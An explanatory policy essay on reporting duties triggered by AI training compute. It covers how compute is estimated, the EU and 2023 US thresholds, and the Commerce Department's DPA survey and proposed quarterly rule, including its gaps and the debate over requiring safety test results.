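# Reporting and registration duties triggered by AI training compute

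## What a reporting-only compute threshold is and why governments want one

Some governments have set legal thresholds for compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on a duty. If the only duty is to give the government information, such as who is running a training run or that one is about to start, the rule sets a reporting-only compute threshold. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set such a threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high, but it imposes heavier duties along with the duty to notify.

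Calls for such rules began because governments knew so little. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about the leading models. Outsiders can estimate the rest only roughly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the scale of AI training, searched for every public model trained with more than 10^25 operations and had found 33 by mid-2025, but it rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, its staff worked backwards from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tried it on models whose training compute they knew. They could not tell whether another 22 models exceeded 10^25 operations, which the developers could have settled by disclosing the figures.

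### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. It is easy to confuse with speed, which is operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10^26 operations would take more than half a million chip-weeks. Most operations in AI training are floating-point operations, which computers use for numbers with a fractional part, so the usual unit is the FLOP.

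A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from two numbers it has to choose anyway. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, set out the reasoning. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much, or four more. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

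*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Take a model with a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of text. Six times 10^12 times 1.7 × 10^13 comes to roughly 10^26 FLOP, which is the old American line and ten times the European one.

Many large models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Erben and colleagues say that *N* should then include only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. If the trillion-parameter model above activates a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute drops to about 10^25 FLOP. One model can therefore exceed a legal threshold while another with the same total number of parameters does not.

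The formula leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, mainly those that grow with the length of the texts, but it works well in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

A second, hardware-based method is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed near 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues would have developers report both results, because officials would know from a large mismatch that something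 needs explaining.

People disagree more about what to include in the total than about how to calculate it. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. They wrote that later refinement usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case. The Commission also counts refinement and the compute used to generate artificial training text that is not public, but it leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. Its broader rule suits more recent models better. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model in the later phase. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for one part of that phase, training models to reason, had been growing tenfold every three to five months. The choice of definition can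 determine whether the rule applies to a developer close to the threshold.

### From a notice to a licence

Laws can attach very different duties to the same number. In rough order of burden they run as follows.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Cost if the model turns out to be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell an authority that it plans a training run, or that a model has crossed the line | A short filing |
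| Register | Join an official list and keep the entry current | A filing and regular updates |
| Report details | Hand over facts about compute, data, security or tests it has already run | Staff time and some exposure of trade secrets |
| Test and mitigate | Look for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks | Specialist work, perhaps changes to the model |
| Obtain a licence | Wait for permission | Delay, perhaps refusal |

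A reporting-only trigger covers only the first three rows of the table. The line between those rows and the fourth is less clear than the table suggests, since a developer that must hand over its test results has some reason to run tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorted the requirements of frontier AI regulation into four groups, all of which consisted of telling the government something: notice of a training run, an account of security, reports on large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests.

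These thresholds require only information because compute is a loose indicator of risk. Heim and Koessler break the connection into three links. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Each link is loose, and the looseness accumulates, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Any threshold will capture some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. They therefore recommend that compute trigger only provisional requirements that are easy to meet, and that more burdensome ones wait for better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

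A reporting-only threshold can rest on a rough measure like compute because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to file a form. American tax law has a similar rule for businesses, which must report any single transaction in which they receive more than $10,000 in cash. Most of these payments are presumably legal, but an honest business loses only the time it takes to fill in the form. If the government froze every such payment pending an investigation, it would need a far better test of guilt than the size of the sum. A threshold that imposes safety duties likewise needs a better test of risk, because the developer of a harmless model would have to carry out a programme of testing and might have to release the model late.

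This argument has two weaknesses. First, the errors do little harm partly because the duty itself does so little. A notice doesn't make a model safer, and if a government does nothing with the notices it receives, the correctly caught models produce no more benefit than the wrongly caught ones. Second, reporting may do harm beyond the time spent on the form. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) presents required reporting as one possible policy without prescribing it, and warns that an office holding every leading developer's plans would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. An official who leaves for a job at one of the firms could also take valuable knowledge along. These risks rise with the level of detail reported, which is an argument for staying near the top of the table.

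Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold. The two best-known thresholds do the opposite. The American order required only reporting and started at 10^26, while the EU requires testing and risk reduction at a threshold ten times lower. The two governments had different aims, so this is hardly a contradiction, but it suggests that neither chose its number by weighing the consequences of errors in this way.

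### Why compute

AI development has three main technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can govern computing power much more easily than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and it is then very hard to tell who has it. Large-scale computing needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Officials can count the chips, owners can deny people access to them, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones.

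Heim and Koessler made the narrower case for using training compute to trigger a legal duty, largely because firms can estimate it before training begins. Large runs are so expensive that firms plan them carefully, which makes those estimates good. By contrast, no one can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before people are using it. The expense also helps keep smaller developers below a compute threshold. At the 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in chip time and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, more than most start-ups or university groups could spend on one model.

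Later work has been kinder to some of these claims than to others. On timing, Erben and colleagues agree, and put the moment of reasonable certainty at about one to three weeks before the main training run begins. They inferred this from limited public information and the economics of large purchases, since developers publish little about their schedules. (Lennart Heim is an author of all three works, so their agreement is worth less than that of three separate teams.)

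Few firms were affected when the thresholds were set, but this will not be true for long. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from about a dozen developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likewise lists as an advantage that only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. But a fixed threshold catches more models every year as chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from one in February 2025, xAI's Grok-3, to about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. This growth is easier to manage with a reporting duty than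 with a testing duty, although officials still have to read the reports. With that workload in mind, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and aim to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

The case for reporting thresholds is weakest on verification. Ansari's survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no regime with an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure is right, or that a developer has disclosed every run, so in practice regulators rely on what developers tell them. This contrasts with Sastry and colleagues' description of computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, although cloud companies do know how much of it their customers use.

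Researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI note that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that newer methods, which draw more ability out of each operation, have made total compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. They still think it useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because developers roughly allocate it in advance, auditors can examine it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across firms. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, similarly considers compute a useful first screen but inadequate as a whole system of regulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts the measure for now in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, but would prefer thresholds based on ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that some misfit is unavoidable, since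 risk rises gradually and a legal threshold is a fixed cutoff. These limits weaken the case for basing safety duties on compute alone. They do less to weaken the case for a reporting duty, because compute only has to be accurate enough to identify which developers regulators should ask for information.

### What a government could do with the answers

A notice can be short. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that before a training run a developer could report the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the training data and the model's expected level of ability.

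Officials can use these reports to count how many developers are working at this scale and see whether the number is growing. Wrong estimates can do harm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken American estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure to build more American ones.

A notice at the start of training gives a government time to prepare. Training a leading model usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so the government has about that long to find testers, computers and people with the right expertise. The notice can include little information about the risk because the model does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore propose a short first notice, followed by a fuller report when training ends.

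In an emergency, the useful part of the file may be a contact's name and telephone number. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if officials could trace serious harm to a particular model, they could work with the company whose machines were running it to shut it down. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) adds that governments with such records could alert one another quickly.

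The information can also help governments write later rules. Hadfield and colleagues expected that running a register would build expertise inside government and help lawmakers see where a stricter rule would be worth having. Reporting could also help keep the threshold itself up to date. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. To do that, the regulator has to know how much compute that run used, and developers seldom publish the figure.

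## The 2023 US order, the survey of developers and the proposed quarterly rule

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions about AI. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models. A president can instruct federal departments directly but needs a power granted by Congress to demand anything of a private company, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on supplying the national defense.

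### Who had to report, and on what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) placed the duty on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

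The duty began when a company planned to build a model, but the company could not check that last condition until the model existed, so the order added a compute threshold. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but the likely one is that biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have excluded nearly all of them, including any that could help someone design a pathogen.

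Both thresholds counted "integer or floating-point operations", which is slightly broader than FLOP, so a developer could not stay below either threshold by doing part of the arithmetic with integers.

Companies had to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis". The first was their current and planned training, and how they protected it against intruders. The second was who owned and held each model's weights, and how the companies protected those weights. Weights are the learned values that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. The third was the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The same section of the order set a separate reporting duty for owners of large computing clusters.

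Companies did not have to wait for an answer before training or releasing anything. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), "It doesn't limit what they can develop."

### The power to study an industry

The DPA's better-known power lets a president require factories to fill government orders ahead of others. Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, also lets the president obtain records, reports and sworn testimony from any person, and inspect premises, as necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence stating that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

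The AI reports depended on that sentence. Officials needed an industry to study and a reason it mattered to defense. They did not have to show that a developer had broken a law or held a defense contract.

Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had been surveying industries long before anyone proposed using the power on AI developers. When BIS put its survey procedure into regulations in 2015, it received two comments and made no changes in response.

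Under the *Industrial Base Surveys* regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends a letter with a list of questions and a deadline, and the recipient must answer in full. A company that gives totals where BIS asked for individual figures has not complied, and it cannot refuse to answer because it promised a customer secrecy. If it doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a company that can afford a very large training run, so the court order and the threat of prison are the stronger reasons to comply.

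BIS can exempt some recipients, including firms with no physical presence in the United States and firms less than a year old. The exemption for young firms could matter because a new AI laboratory can raise enough money within months for a very large training run.

The law also requires BIS to define the scope and purpose of a survey before sending it, and bars it from asking for facts that the government can already get from an authoritative source. These limits did little to restrict BIS here, because the government had no authoritative source on unreleased models.

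BIS still had to link the survey to defense, and it explained its reasoning most fully in a September 2024 notice in the Federal Register (2024). BIS wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI to make their equipment more manoeuvrable and accurate, and that makers of signals-intelligence equipment use it to filter out noise. More general models could extend these uses. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models, planned to build them or had the hardware to build them, in order to decide whether to stimulate their development. By this reasoning, the survey resembled a study of any other defense supply, such as castings or microchips. Critics later disputed whether the DPA's authority extended this far.

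### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent its questions on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

The public heard about the survey mostly from remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at Stanford's Hoover Institution. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quotes her saying companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model". That was much broader than the order, which applied only above the threshold. Second-hand accounts introduced other errors. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin, said companies had to report ownership of the training data, but the order refers to ownership of the model weights.

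Three days after BIS sent the survey, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information". For most developers, this information concerned future models. Even in September, BIS believed that the threshold lay above "all or virtually all models in use", and Grok-3, the first public model known to cross it, was still months away. BIS would have had almost no companies to question if the duty had applied only to finished models, but it also covered companies that intended to develop one, so BIS could question them a model generation in advance.

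A survey of this kind describes companies' activities only at the time they fill it in, while the order called for continuing reports. It also covers only the companies that receive the letter. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) points out that the survey regulations didn't require anyone to report until BIS asked. A company that BIS had overlooked could therefore train a model of any size without having to report it.

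### The proposed quarterly rule

On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting duty to deal with both problems. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), now described the January survey as a pilot. The new rule would require companies to report every quarter without being asked. The public had until 11 October to comment.

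The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would have covered universities and research centres as well as businesses. DeepSeek, which trains its models in China, would not have had to give notice.

A training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered a notice if the company was conducting it or planned to do so within six months. Acquiring a large computing cluster also triggered a notice. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

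| What the company does | When |
|---|---|
| E-mails BIS a notice of the activities it plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers the questions that BIS sends back | Within 30 calendar days of receiving them |
| Corrects an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 calendar days of hearing from BIS, as often as necessary |
| Answers requests for clarification | Within 7 calendar days, unless BIS grants more time |
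| Confirms that it has nothing to report, if that is so | On each notice date for seven quarters after its last notice of activity |

In a hypothetical case, a company reports a planned run on 15 April, receives questions from BIS on 25 April and answers them on 25 May. BIS tells the company on 1 June that one answer is incomplete, and the company corrects it by 15 June. BIS then asks for a clarification on 20 June and receives it by 27 June, a little over ten weeks after the first notice. A run that began in April could be nearly over by the time BIS had complete answers. The process could take longer because the rule set deadlines only for the companies, not for BIS.

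Companies would file a notice every three months, each covering the next six months. A training run planned well in advance would therefore appear in two notices, and BIS could see whether the company had delayed, enlarged or dropped it.

The seven-quarter requirement kept a company in contact with BIS between large runs. If a company reported its last activity in April 2025, it would have to confirm that it had nothing to report on every notice date from July 2025 to January 2027, and could stop in April 2027. Any new large run would restart the count. A company that had never reported an activity did not have to confirm anything. Without that exemption, every adult and child in the country would have had to file, because the rule applied to all of them.

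The order applied its threshold of 10^26 operations to the computing power used to train a *model*. BIS kept the number but applied it to a training *run*, which the proposed rule defines as "any process by which an AI model learns from data". Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, treats the threshold as unchanged, but the difference could affect whether a developer has to report. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 to teach the same model to reason, the model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations and crosses the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the developer could argue that it had conducted two runs, neither large enough to report. The definition mentions both pre-training and later refinement, so BIS may have meant to add them together, but it did not say so. This ambiguity would have mattered more each year, as refinement took a growing share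 of the total.

BIS stated explicitly that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, even though a chip often performs them as a single step. The usual formula for training compute also counts them as two.

The proposed rule also dropped danger as a condition for notification, so any training run above the threshold would require a notice. The definition of a dual-use foundation model would matter only for the questions that BIS sent afterwards. Those questions had to cover the order's topics but "may not be limited to" them. A company would therefore commit by e-mail to answering questions it had not yet seen.

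### How much work it would have been

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, wrote that the rule would require little more of a laboratory than an e-mail or two every few months. That is a fair description of the notices, but answering BIS's questions would have taken longer. BIS itself expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters.

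If all 15 were new respondents, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. If there were only five, each would have spent 1,000 hours a year, about half of a full-time job. BIS did not explain how it calculated the total, and its range starts at zero, which suggests that it was unsure which companies the rule would cover.

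PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses* quotes an outside prediction that companies might face staff costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. This looks like a total for the whole industry, because dividing it by the full 5,000 hours gives $114 to $163 an hour, a normal cost for engineers and lawyers. If it were the cost for each company's 333 hours, the rate would be $1,700 to $2,450 an hour, which is hard to believe. Split among 15 companies, the total would be at most about $54,000 each, less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $70 million that a single run at the threshold cost in chip time.

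Small businesses had even less to fear. BIS described all the companies above the thresholds as well-resourced technology firms.

The hours spent on reporting don't measure the harm a leak could cause. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how the agency should collect and store it.

### A run between two notices

Quarterly notices can miss a fast project. Suppose that on 15 April a company has no plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it rightly reports none in its notice. On 1 May it decides to train such a model, and it finishes on 30 June. Its next notice is due on 15 July, after the run is over.

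BIS evidently wanted companies to report activities they had already carried out as well as those they planned. In its introduction to the rule, the agency wrote that companies would report activities that "occurred during that quarter" and those planned for the following six months. The rule's opening paragraph requires a notice from anyone who "engages in, or plans" to engage in, a large run. The law firm Covington & Burling also read the duty as applying to both actual conduct and intent.

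The paragraph on what the notice must contain mentions only activities planned in the six months after the notice, and BIS's example looks forward from 15 April to 15 October. A company that followed this paragraph exactly would list its plans from 15 July onwards and leave out the run it had just finished. It would have a reasonable defence, because American courts generally give the text of a regulation more weight than its introduction. The better reading is that the company would still have to send a notice in July, but no provision clearly requires it to mention the finished run.

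The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked BIS in its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, to have the quarterly reports also cover "prior applicable activities". Adding a few words to the rule to require this would have closed the gap.

BIS might still have learned of the run. If the company had another large run to announce in July, BIS would have sent it questions, including one about tests on models it had already developed. If it had nothing else planned, the run could have stayed unreported. A company still within its seven quarters would have had to confirm that it had no activities to report, and on the narrow reading it could have done so truthfully.

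Such a run is physically possible, since a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could finish it in about a month. Such a sudden decision is less plausible, because a company must reserve the chips and prepare the data well beforehand. Much depends on what counts as a plan, which BIS did not define. Erben and colleagues estimated that developers become reasonably certain of a run's compute only one to three weeks before it starts. If so, a company about to begin on 1 May might still have considered its plan unsettled on 15 April.

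Even on the broad reading, BIS would have learned of this run two weeks after it ended, and would have waited at least another month for details if the company used its full 30 days. A duty tied to the start of training rather than to fixed calendar dates would have given BIS more warning, but companies would have found it harder to plan for.

### What officials said they had received

In October 2024 the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they owned that could do such training. These notifications covered the main topics in the order, but the department did not say how many companies had answered, who they were, how large a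 run any of them was planning, or what the tests had found.

Confidentiality explains much of this silence. BIS treats everything that companies submit in its surveys as confidential. The head of the agency may publish it only after deciding that secrecy would harm the national defense, and an official who wilfully leaks it faces the same fine and prison term as someone who refuses to answer a survey. BIS could publish totals if the industry were large, but with 15 companies at most, even a total can reveal what one of them submitted. If BIS disclosed that one company was planning a run of 10^27 operations, the others could probably guess which.

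When BIS said in September that virtually no model had reached the threshold, it cited Epoch AI's public tracking of large models, although by then it had its own survey of the developers. Confidentiality rules do not fully explain this choice, since a count of respondents alone would have revealed very little. Perhaps the agency wanted a source it was free to quote.

Officials' other remarks revealed little about what the reports contained. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network in June 2024 that, before releasing their systems, the companies were giving the government much more detailed test information than they published. He added that the government had no authority to make them publish it. At a December event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the moderator asked him which parts of the order the next administration absolutely had to keep. He spoke of infrastructure,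 safe systems, talent and competition with China, but did not single out the reports.

The Commerce Department's *Investing in American Competitiveness* (2025), a review of four years' work published that January, mentions the survey in one sentence. According to that sentence, BIS questioned the developers to make sure that the government had "a complete picture of the most advanced capabilities" and of how reliable and available they were for national defense. The department did not disclose whether BIS obtained such a picture. The quarterly rule was still a proposal on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

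## How notices about compute came to include safety test results

The 2023 order and the rule proposed under it called for companies to report on both compute and risk. A company can answer questions about compute with a number, a date or an address. Reporting on risk, including red-team results and the security of model weights, takes judgement, because someone has to decide which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and which results are worrying.

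The request for safety test results is older than the request for compute figures. A duty that combines them is therefore only partly a case of mission creep, in which an agency starts by counting computers and ends up reviewing safety.

### Test results came first

In July 2023, three months before the order, seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the text. The companies promised to test major new models for dangerous abilities, with outside experts' help, and to publish the results. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments and one another. The commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. They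 set no compute threshold and did not require companies to tell anyone before training a model.

The order made much of this compulsory. Its list of tests closely resembles the companies' own. Both cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect the outside world, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order left out bias and other social risks, whose inclusion would have been hard to justify under a law on national defense. It also left out chemical and radiological weapons, although its definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions them.

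| Information | Commitments, July 2023 | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for large training runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large computing clusters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security of model weights | A promise to protect them | A report to government | A report to government |
| Red-team results | Published, where responsible | A report to government | A report to government |
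| Other safety or security matters | A promise to work toward sharing | No | Yes |

The order therefore added compute notices to an existing practice of safety testing. Combining the two makes sense because officials can learn from a notice of a training run which company to ask for test results later. Confidential reports could also include findings that a company thought too dangerous to publish.

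The order required companies to report test results but did not plainly require anyone to run a test. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted in the four areas. After that, the reports were to cover tests based on the guidance.

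### How officials described the survey

When BIS sent out its survey in January 2024, officials talked mostly about the tests. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quoted Raimondo as saying that companies would share "the safety data" so that the government could review it. The White House announcement also singled out "AI safety test results". *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (Boak, 2024) quoted Buchanan as saying that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release, and that "companies need to meet that bar". But Boak also reported that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so it was unclear what the bar was. The order also did not let the government block a release if it disliked the results.

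The Commerce Department again put test results first in October 2024, ahead of training plans and clusters. By June 2026, the trade publication CIO Dive was describing the revoked duty as a requirement for AI companies "to submit their safety tests", without mentioning compute.

Industry comments on the proposed rule suggest that BIS's survey asked how companies made safety decisions as well as what their tests had found. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wanted more room to explain how companies decide whether to "pause" development and what role outside evaluators play. It also expected BIS to revise the survey's set of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Questions about safety decisions were probably within the scope of the order, which covered measures "to meet safety objectives".

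### Four topics and an open list

Under the September 2024 rule, a company that gave a quarterly notice would have received questions on four topics:

- current and planned training, and the security of the training process;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them;
- red-team results, and what the company has done to meet safety objectives;
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

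The order contains the first three almost word for word, but not the last. BIS nevertheless attributes all four to the order in its Federal Register introduction to the rule, then refers to "obligations 1–3" in the next paragraph. The attribution may have been an editing mistake, but it presented BIS's own addition as an instruction from the president.

The rule also said that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. The fourth topic was broad but covered only safety, reliability and national security. The extra phrase would have let BIS also ask about a company's finances, staff or electricity contracts, and change its questions every quarter without proposing another rule.

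BIS would still have had to define the scope and purpose of a survey, and the DPA would still have required a connection to national defense. The open list was also less strange to BIS than to an AI laboratory, because BIS routinely asks about employment, finances, supply chains and research in its industry surveys. Its staff therefore had little reason to promise a short questionnaire.

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) pointed out that the rule's binding text left out NIST's guidance and the four areas of testing, which the order had mentioned. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wanted BIS to restore both. It also found an error that BIS had copied from the order, which referred to measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests. If a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a higher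 score means the model is more dangerous.

"Mission creep" is therefore a fair description of the fourth topic and the open list, but not of the test results. BIS never sent a question under the proposed rule, so those additions were never used.

### Why BIS wanted the results

BIS gave three defense-related reasons. Unreliable models in military products could cause accidents, so the government needed to know how developers had tested their models. Enemies might disable or manipulate models, so the government needed to know how well developers had protected them. Enemies might also use models to make weapons. To prepare defenses or prevent theft and misuse, the government needed to know what dangerous abilities developers had found.

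The argument from reliability is the closest to an ordinary industrial survey, since a government that buys armour wants to know how the manufacturer tested it. The argument about weapons is harder to fit under a law on defense supply. A test of whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen reveals little about what American factories can produce, although it matters a great deal to national defense in the everyday sense. An opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing made a similar objection to the demand for "testing results".

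### Leaks, and the temptation not to test

Industry mainly complained about workload and secrecy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said each report would need staff from computing, modelling, red-teaming, business forecasting and legal teams. Part of that workload comes from including safety test results, since a notice of the training run alone would need far fewer people.

Combining them also makes a leak more dangerous. A stolen notice might show a competitor how large a company's next model will be, but a stolen red-team report could show an attacker which safeguards fail. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held data and objected to the use of e-mail. If a company sends an encrypted file in one message and its password in another, an intruder who gets into the inbox has both. (The rule required e-mail only for the notices, and left BIS to decide how companies should send their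 answers.)

BIS could reply that the DPA already required it to keep the information confidential, but that requirement would not stop hackers. Supporters of the rule also took this danger seriously. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would protect algorithmic secrets, the location of weights and cybersecurity details. The middle level would let BIS share test results with selected agencies, and the lowest would cover facts that could do little harm. MIRI insisted that the sensitivity of the information did not justify weak reporting. Good protection answers much of the security objection, and BIS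 could address it further by requesting less information.

Another worry is that a duty to report test results discourages testing, because a company that has run no tests has no bad results to report. SIIA, the Chamber and CCIA (2024), another technology trade association, did not raise this worry in their comments, perhaps because the largest developers had already promised to test and needed the results for their own decisions. The incentive not to test would matter more for a newer company that had made no such promise.

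BIS could have reduced the temptation by asking about particular tests. METR suggested several, including a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and studies of how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. If a company then gave no result for a well-known test, BIS would at least have a reason to ask a follow-up question.

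The Future of Life Institute went much further and asked for all the raw data, including odd results that testers might otherwise discard, and anonymous profiles of the testers. It argued that averages can hide the results that matter most. Suppose 100 biologists try to get help with a weapon, and the model makes them 10% more effective on average. Ten of them might have gained 20% and another ten nothing. A government worried about a single attacker needs to know about the ten who gained most. But a company that must hand over every odd result has more reason to run fewer and smaller tests.

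### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Companies must already report facts such as their income and accidents to American agencies, and a count of chips or operations is a similar kind of fact. A First Amendment objection is stronger when the government asks for an opinion, such as whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards are adequate.

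In the same month that BIS proposed its rule, a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. Those reports were for publication and concerned political controversies, whereas BIS wanted confidential answers about technical risks. These differences make the AI duty easier to defend, but they don't settle whether it is constitutional.

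SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber made no constitutional argument. But SIIA came close to the underlying complaint when it asked for open-ended answers so that companies would not have to describe their decisions in BIS's terms.

### No obvious place to stop

Supporters of the rule unintentionally provided the best evidence that the questions had no natural limit. MIRI's suggestions included:

- companies' internal forecasts of what AI will be able to do;
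- details of employees who had recently left, especially those with access to sensitive information;
- procedures for shutting down a model or a data centre, and any drills;
- agreements with electricity suppliers;
- data on cloud customers whose computing fell below the reporting threshold.

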